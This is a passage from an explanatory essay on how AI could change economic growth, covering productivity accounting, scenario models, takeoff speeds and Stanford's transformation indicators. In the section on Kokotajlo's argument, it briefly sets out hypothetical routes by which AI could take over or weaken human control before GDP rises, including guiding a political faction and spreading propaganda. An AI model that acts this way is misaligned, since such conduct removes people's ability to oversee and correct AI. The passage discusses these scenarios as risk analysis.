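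If AI services have sales of 0.5% of GDP and become 10% cheaper to produce, GDP rises by only 0.05%. But current sales are a poor guide to the gain when AI takes over new work. In the earlier accountant example, AI sales rise by $5,000 but the firm saves $95,000. Recent studies therefore apply the theorem to the tasks that AI makes cheaper and weight each task by its share of total costs.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this method in 2024. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists his assumptions alongside those of 13 other forecasts. Acemoglu assumed that AI could automate 20% of US tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the saving in labour costs on those tasks at 27%. If labour makes up about 57% of all costs, productivity rises by 0.71% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

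Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic, work through a larger case. By 2030, AI can help with 30% of the tasks that people do, people use it 40% of the time on those tasks, and each use lowers costs by 0.45 in logarithms, or 36%. Labour earns 60% of income, so

rise in productivity ≈ 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3% in total since 2024. For mid-2026, they estimate that AI affects 14% of tasks and that people use it on 10% of the occasions when they could. With the gains they assume for each use, the same formula gives a rise of only 0.25% to 0.38% so far. Bank of America's estimate of the aggregate effect is lower still, at 0.1%, Fortune (2026) reports.

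### Why large gains break the approximation

Hulten's theorem holds the weights fixed, but a large fall in costs changes them. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 that the resulting error depends on how an industry's weight moves as its productivity changes. Each further productivity gain adds less to GDP if the industry's share of spending falls, and more if it rises.

Suppose tasks that make up 10% of costs become ten times cheaper. The effect on GDP depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can use more of the cheaper tasks in place of the others.

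| Elasticity between tasks | Rise in total output | Cheaper tasks' share of costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 3% |
| 1 | 26% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 53% |

The theorem gives 26% in every case. For a 1% gain, all three elasticities would give almost exactly the same answer, 0.1%.

Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, which is why their exact solution for the example above is 0.029 rather than 0.032. In their most extreme scenario, the theorem gives a productivity gain of about 15%, and the full model gives 13.4%.

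An elasticity below 1 also means the tasks AI can't do limit total output. A hospital with instant diagnoses still needs nurses and beds. At an elasticity of 0.5, making a tenth of all tasks free would raise output by at most 23%, no matter how much of that work was done. But the limit rises quickly as AI takes over more tasks. Output could be four times as large at most if half of all tasks were free, and a hundred times as large if 90% were.

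When AI makes tasks cheaper, it also affects each industry's share of GDP. Cunningham describes an OECD study that adds up three effects: the direct productivity gain in each industry, the benefit to other industries from cheaper supplies, and a loss as industries with slow productivity growth become a larger part of the economy. The OECD's main estimate of the total is 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

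### When AI sales replace other sales

Suppose households used to pay translators $50 million a year and now pay $5 million for AI that does the job equally well. The AI sector gains $5 million and the translation industry loses $50 million. Nominal GDP falls by $45 million until households spend the difference on something else and the translators find other work.

When AI replaces human translators, measured real GDP depends on whether statisticians count human and AI translations as the same service. If they do, they record a large fall in price and no change in output, and real GDP rises once the translators produce something else. If they don't, they miss the price fall, and real GDP appears to shrink.

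The gain to GDP therefore depends on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9% by 2030 and GDP is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI. If the wages of office workers and professionals adjusted immediately, fewer people would be out of work and the gain would be 36.6%. Both figures leave out a possible fall in demand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that the model calculates only what the economy can produce, not whether people who have lost their income can buy it.

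### The case for slow effects

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, measure how much earlier automation contributed to American growth. They treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks well below 1. They take output, capital and labour from official industry data, which don't show which tasks firms automated each year. For that, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". They also assume that firms first automate the tasks where labour is unusually expensive.

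In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches to a machine when it becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The benefit comes later because machines keep improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate the difference at 3 percentage points a year or more. After 20 years, a machine's productivity relative to a worker's would be at least 80% higher than at the time of the switch.

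They then calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines and workers improved at their actual rates, US businesses would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) between 1950 and 2023. When machines do only a fixed set of tasks, the rest of production soon limits the gains from improving them.

This makes automation very important, but it took seven decades to have that effect. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 in the simulations. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry did, income becomes infinite in the model around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases because automation speeds up research, which makes more automation possible.

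These dates are not robust. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critical essay, quotes an earlier version of the paper in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might be detectable only after 2100. Applying the historical pattern to AI is also problematic. The $5,000 accounting service saves the firm 95% on the day it switches, whereas Jones and Tonetti's machines start out no cheaper than the worker. A technology that is far cheaper than labour from the start could raise output much sooner.

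### The case for fast effects

Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) gives very different results. In the model, investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. World growth then rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) finds that, with its model's standard settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. The paper also tests a version in which investors are uncertain about AI, developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. Growth in that version still reaches 12% once AI can do 40% of tasks.

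GATE gets these results even though it accounts for the limits set by other tasks. Its standard setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, close to the 0.5 in Anthropic's model. GATE differs from Jones and Tonetti mainly in speed. Companies can build computing capacity much faster than a population grows, so the supply of AI workers multiplies within a few years.

The numbers are not credible as forecasts. The model's standard settings produce growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They also imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The model assumes that software can replace people in every task, without robots or other equipment. It also leaves out progress in other technologies, and including that progress would raise growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be very confident either that explosive growth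 will happen or that it won't.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are more sceptical of double-digit growth within a decade. By Nolan's account, Moll lists five conditions for explosive growth: automation spreads much faster than in the past, people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, total demand absorbs the new output, no major AI-related cyber incidents occur, and AI starts improving itself through automated research.

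### Feedback between research sectors

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) examine how research in one field can speed up research in others. For example, better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips make software cheaper to develop.

An example shows why such links matter. Suppose every 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software. Each round is smaller than the last, and the total, including the first 1%, comes to 2.5%. Suppose the same is true of chips. If a 1% improvement in either field also leads to a 0.5% improvement in the other, and both start with a 1% improvement, each gains 1.1% in the next round, 1.21% in the one after, and so on without limit, which neither could do alone. In practice, each round takes time, and the returns could fall as the easier discoveries run out.

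The link between AI and research is much weaker in Anthropic's model. Research funding follows a fixed path as a share of GDP, so AI increases research mainly by making the economy larger. A 5% rise in GDP would lift annual productivity growth only from 1% to about 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6% larger by 2030 than without AI. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

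### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

The forecasts in Cunningham's collection run from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Cunningham concluded that the main disagreement is about how capable AI will become. The highest forecasts support this, since they assume AI will eventually do every kind of work.

Among the lower estimates, adoption matters about as much as the amount of work within AI's reach. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated in 2023 that AI could raise output by 18% over ten years, about 25 times Acemoglu's figure. They assumed a 30% gain in productivity, close to Acemoglu's 27% saving, but applied it to all cognitive work, which they put at 60% of the economy. This difference in the amount of work within AI's reach accounts for a factor of about five. Another factor of four comes from Acemoglu's assumption that firms will automate only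 23% of that work.

Anthropic's three scenarios allow a similar comparison within a single model. They are illustrations, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
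| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because firms invest in the capital that AI needs. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than without AI, and this extra capital accounts for more than half of the rise in GDP.

Hulten's formula gives a productivity effect 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. A factor of 2.5 comes from the number of tasks AI can affect, 3 from how often people use it, and 2.7 from the gain per use. If the gain per use depends only on AI's capabilities, they account for a little under two thirds of the difference and adoption accounts for the rest. But the gain also depends on how well firms reorganise their work, so the split is less clear.

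One survey suggests that economists' growth forecasts differ more because of disagreement about AI's economic effects than about how fast AI will progress. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress was by 2030, and what growth to expect in each case. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of progress accounted for 16.1% of the variance in forecasts of GDP growth for 2030, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about how likely each level was. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

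This doesn't refute Cunningham, who compared published forecasts that include far more extreme views of AI. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two economists could imagine quite different AI systems when they think of "rapid" progress, and their disagreement about capability would then look like one about economics.

Still, the economists' growth forecasts are surprisingly low. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which goes further than Anthropic's extreme scenario. Yet the median economist expected GDP to grow about 3.3% a year over the five years to 2030, compared with an average of about 7% a year between 2024 and 2030 in Anthropic's scenario.

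Slow adoption was the reason the economists gave most often for modest growth, but it is unlikely to explain on its own why their growth rates differ so much from those in Anthropic's scenario. In the rapid scenario, they expected AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030, not far below the 30% of labour tasks that AI performs in Anthropic's scenario, though the two measures aren't identical. The difference in growth could come from how much each use of AI raises productivity. If the gain were 35%, as in the modest scenario, instead of 123%, the same amount of AI use would raise total factor productivity by about 5% instead of 13%.

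## How much warning would GDP give before much faster growth?

GDP would give about three years' warning in the base case, in which the AI sector starts at 0.1% of GDP and doubles every year. From the time the sector first adds one percentage point to GDP growth, it takes 3.2 years for total growth to reach 10% a year and 6.8 years for the sector to make up half the economy.

A smaller starting share would delay all of these dates without changing the time between them. In the waiting-time formula, the time the sector takes to go from one share to another depends only on those two shares and the growth gap. In the base case, it takes 3.6 years to go from 1% to 10% of GDP, whether it began at 0.1% or at one part in a million. An economist who underestimates today's AI sector tenfold will therefore predict the first extra point 3.4 years too late, but the predicted length of the warning will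 not change.

The next table shows how much warning GDP would give at other growth rates, assuming the rest of the economy grows 2% a year. Like the earlier results, these are conditional.

| Annual growth of the AI sector | From one extra point to 10% GDP growth | From one extra point to half of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.8 years | 13.6 years |
| 50% | 5.8 years | 10.0 years |
| 100% | 3.2 years | 6.8 years |
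| 200% | 2.0 years | 4.9 years |
| 300% | 1.5 years | 4.2 years |

The usable warning is shorter, because one extra point of growth is hard to tell from ordinary variation. An observer who waits for three extra points in a single year would need BEA's first estimate, published a month after that year ends. In the base case, the year of 10% GDP growth would begin about five months after that estimate.

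The warning could also be a false alarm, since a sector whose growth gap is shrinking can add a percentage point or two to GDP growth before its contribution fades.

### Hanson's growth modes

World output may have sped up in this way before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of economic history as a few modes of growth, each with its own constant rate. The paper uses 54 estimates of world output, most inferred from population. A sum of four exponential curves fits them with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which accelerates continuously and reaches infinity in 2004.

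The share formula applies to a sum of exponentials just as it does to an AI sector plus the rest of the economy. The last column below shows how long, by that formula, each mode took to grow from 1% to half of the combined output of that mode and the one before it.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Became the largest | From 1% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | |
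| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 5,700 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 410 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 130 years |

Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum can't produce a change as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. He therefore tried a more flexible formula with three modes:

output = (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)^(1/*m*)

Here *x* is the old mode and *y* the new one. If *m* is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A larger *m* means the new mode replaces the old one more readily, and a value near zero means each makes the other more productive. Total growth is still a weighted average of the two growth rates, but the odds of the new mode's weight now grow at *m* times the growth gap.

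Hanson's estimate of *m* is 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. The move to farming was therefore 2.4 times as fast as in a plain sum, while the move to industry took more than ten times as long. With these values, farming's weight goes from 1% to half in about 2,500 years, or fewer than three of its own doubling times. Industry doubles every 6.3 years but needs about 450 years, or 71 doublings, for the same rise.

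His explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other more, because better farming freed workers for industry, while industrial technology spread to farms. An *m* of 0.094 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1.1, about the same as the earlier estimate for computers.

### What another growth mode would mean for warning

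To guess at a fourth mode, Hanson assumed that the next speedup would resemble one of the earlier ones. He counted the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. In the plain sum, the next doubling time would then be 4 years, 1 year, 5 weeks or 2.6 weeks. By the share formula, the new mode would grow from 1% to half of output in 36 years, 7 years, 8 months or 4 months, respectively.

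The flexible version, which Hanson prefers, gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If the new mode complemented the old one as strongly as industry complemented farming, GDP would give much more warning. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the new mode would take about five years to go from adding one point to annual growth to having half the weight, compared with less than six months in a plain sum.

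In Hanson's own illustration, a new growth mode adds less than 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2040 and 6 points in 2041. By 2047 the world economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

These numbers depend on very few past transitions. *A note on historical economic growth* calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but finds no strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern. The flexible model has also overestimated recent growth. In that model, industry reaches half the weight in 2020, which implies world growth of about 5.7% a year, nearly twice the actual rate.

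Hanson's test of the model suggests that it predicts speed better than timing. Using only data up to 1900, the model estimates industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. But it predicts that industry reaches half the weight in about 2060 instead of 2020.

Hanson also suggests looking for a new growth mode while it is still small. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Someone in 1750 could have seen the economy's future growth rate in the growth of journals, but would have had trouble knowing that it mattered. Hanson adds that fast-growing activities almost always slow down when they reach the limits of the wider economy.

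### Will output double in four years before it doubles in one?

AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from having minor effects to transforming the world. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. A slow takeoff would give people several years of extraordinary growth in which to react.

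A sector that doubles every year passes this test. With the base-case inputs applied to the world economy, the first four-year doubling begins 6.2 years after the start and ends at 10.2 years. Output never quite doubles in a single year, because the rest of the economy, however small, grows at only 2% and keeps total growth below 100%.

GDP would give almost no warning if the AI sector doubled every month. The sector would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so world output would double in the year after the sector reached 0.024% of the total. In the four years before that, output would have grown by only about 8%, nearly all of it from the rest of the economy. Annual growth would go from 2.0% one year to 100% the next, and by the end of that second year the sector would be almost half of the world economy.

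The amount of warning depends on how quickly the sector doubles. A sector that doubles every year takes more than five years to grow from 2% of output to half. One that doubles every month takes less than six months, so there can't be a four-year period of fast growth before the much faster growth begins.

The boundary is close to AI output tripling every year. Christiano explains why in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post arguing that AI might have little effect on GDP until it was nearly transformative. Suppose AI can do everything people can, so that world output is AI output plus human output. When each is one unit, tripling AI output over the next year takes the total from two units to four. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to one unit, which had already doubled the total. If human output grows 2% a year, the exact boundary is AI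 output growing by a factor of 3.13 a year.

The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than that threshold in 2025, at 4.7-fold, but had slowed to below it by the autumn of 2026, at a pace of 2.4-fold a year.

Christiano named several forces that could slow the takeoff. People and AI may produce more together than separately, capital such as computers takes time to build, and AI's current growth depends partly on rapid increases in investment that can't continue forever. But AI companies might use much of their AI for research on better AI, which would speed up progress while AI was still a small part of the economy. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his criterion, from 30% to 40% or 50%, with most of that probability close to the boundary between fast and slow.

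He thought the biggest question was how much revenue advanced AI would earn before it became transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely. If AI earned only tens or hundreds of billions, the speed of takeoff would depend heavily on how investors valued future AI.

### Could AI matter before GDP moves?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks GDP is the wrong thing to watch. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time, so either could come first.

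He gives several ways in which growth could come second:

- **Cost.** To speed up the whole economy, AI may have to be cheaper than human workers. A single system that costs $1 million a day could still guide a political faction. That is about 0.001% of US GDP, far too little to notice.
- **Speed.** Factories and new products take years to build, while a takeover could be quicker. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
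- **Secrecy.** Rival superpowers might keep their best AI for themselves instead of selling it.
- **Persuasion.** AI propaganda could damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer manage AI's risks.
- **Research.** AI might improve so fast that developers build a dangerous system before companies have finished adopting its harmless predecessors.

Kokotajlo also rejects the argument that transformative AI must be more than five years away because GDP would otherwise be growing faster already. The base case supports him on this point. GDP grows 3.4% in the fifth year and 31.4% in the tenth.

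His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be following its ancient trend. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

One reply disputed the history using population figures. Britain's population grew 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. World population growth rose from 0.09% to 0.18% a year between the same periods. On this reading, growth was already unusual by 1700, especially in the countries that were conquering others. A modern equivalent would be an economy that doubled in 15 years and then in 7, and observers would be certain of the change only at the end.

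Kokotajlo accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported his case less than he had thought. He also agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, and that AI companies' share prices would be better still. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because companies could develop and release AI products much faster than earlier technologies.

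The historical dispute doesn't undermine Kokotajlo's main argument. The share formula doesn't imply that a system's danger is proportional to its sales, so low GDP growth can't rule out a serious risk from AI. His argument doesn't show that the danger will come before faster growth, and he doesn't claim that it does.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economists have also looked for signs of rapid growth in statistics other than GDP. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asked whether computing and AI would push growth past a point after which it kept accelerating, and concluded that this point was not near.

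*Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by Hanson, describes a typical simulation. The workforce stays the same size, capital becomes 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital's share of income rises slowly and growth accelerates, even though the rate of innovation is constant. The mechanism is the same as with a fast-growing sector, with capital in place of the AI sector and labour in place of everything else.

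With an elasticity of 1.25, capital's share of income would rise slowly. By the formula used earlier for falling prices, the ratio of capital's share to labour's grows at only a fifth of the gap between the growth rates of effective capital and labour. If effective capital outgrew labour by 10% a year, capital's share would take about 90 years to rise from 40% to 80%.

Nordhaus proposed six signs that an economy is approaching a singularity:

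- firms can easily substitute capital for labour
- productivity growth rises
- capital's share of income rises
- the capital stock grows faster than output
- information technology becomes a larger part of the capital stock
- more productivity growth escapes the official statistics

Only two of the six tests were positive. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but according to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, each would take about a century or longer to reach the necessary level at its recent pace. Productivity growth was slowing, and the capital stock was shrinking relative to output.

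One person who replied to that summary accepted the results as evidence against a singularity soon, but objected that they rest on a fairly small amount of short-term data. Another limitation is that economy-wide averages dilute the effect of a small sector, just as GDP does. Suppose capital receives 90% of the income in the AI sector and 40% elsewhere. When the sector reaches 1% of GDP, about the share at which it becomes visible in the base case, it has raised capital's share of all income by only half a percentage point.

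### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

In June 2026, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab began publishing an updated set of tests called the Takeoff Tracker, later renamed the Transformation Tracker. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the importance of information capital.

The lab dropped the test of substitution because timely estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and the test of unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes regular figures. It dropped capital relative to output because the ratio could move either way. It might rise if companies built a lot of capital before that capital produced much, but it could fall once machines did most of the work and each unit of capital produced more.

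The table gives the readings from the update of 1 July 2026. The lab describes its indicators as direct measures of economic impact, but some of them should still move before GDP growth. Companies must buy chips, software and power before AI can do much work, and interest rates can rise as soon as people expect to be richer, because they then need a higher return to save. The timing column is based on this reasoning and isn't the lab's own classification.

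| Indicator | Expected timing | Evidence of transformation | Recent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rates | before GDP | mild | high, but within the historical range |
| Computing and similar equipment, as a share of business equipment | before GDP | mild | back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software, as a share of software and research assets | before GDP | mild | rising since the pandemic |
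| Software and research, as a share of business assets | before GDP | strong | continuing a long rise |
| Growth of electricity generation | before GDP | mild | slightly above average |
| Growth of energy use | before GDP | neutral | near average |
| Output growth | with GDP | neutral | near average |
| Total factor productivity growth | with GDP | neutral | no change from recent years |
| Labour productivity growth | with GDP | neutral | no change from recent years |
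| Capital's share of income | with GDP | strong | continuing a long rise |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | with GDP | neutral | flat or slightly falling |
| Highest capital share along any industry's supply chain | with GDP | neutral | flat, below its earlier peak |

The supply-chain measures give the share of each dollar spent on a product that becomes income for capital, either at the producer or at any of its suppliers. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make more machines without any human labour.

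Five of the six indicators that should move early show at least mild evidence, compared with one of the six that should move with GDP. The early stage of an AI transformation would produce this pattern, but an ordinary investment boom would produce much the same one. Computing equipment last made up this large a share of business equipment in the early 2000s, and no explosive growth followed.

The lab's method also makes positive readings fairly easy to get. For each indicator, it fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, then simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010. An indicator shows mild evidence if its average over the past year is higher than 80% of the simulated values, and strong evidence if it is higher than 95% of them. By chance alone, two or three of twelve indicators would show at least mild evidence.

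An indicator can also get a strong reading just by continuing a trend that began long before modern AI. The lab deliberately allows this because it counts a persistent trend as evidence. Both strong readings come from such trends, so neither indicates a recent acceleration.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) counted seven neutral readings, three mild and two strong in its first report in May. By July, only the reading for real interest rates had changed, from neutral to mild. The lab found no decisive evidence of transformation in either month.

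Its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, was more optimistic about productivity. He told Fortune in February 2026 that US productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade, and that AI investment was starting to pay off. But he wanted to see several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend. The 1.3-point difference is smaller than the normal yearly variation in GDP growth.

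Employment data can show effects on small groups that are hard to see in totals. The lab also follows 25,000 firms' payrolls and compares the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and grown 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, it has grown 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. The youngest group made up only 7.4% of workers in the sample, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total.

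Economists disagree about whether AI caused that decline. The lab cites one study that attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work, and another suggesting that some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT was released. Even if AI is responsible, fewer jobs for young programmers wouldn't show that output is about to grow faster.
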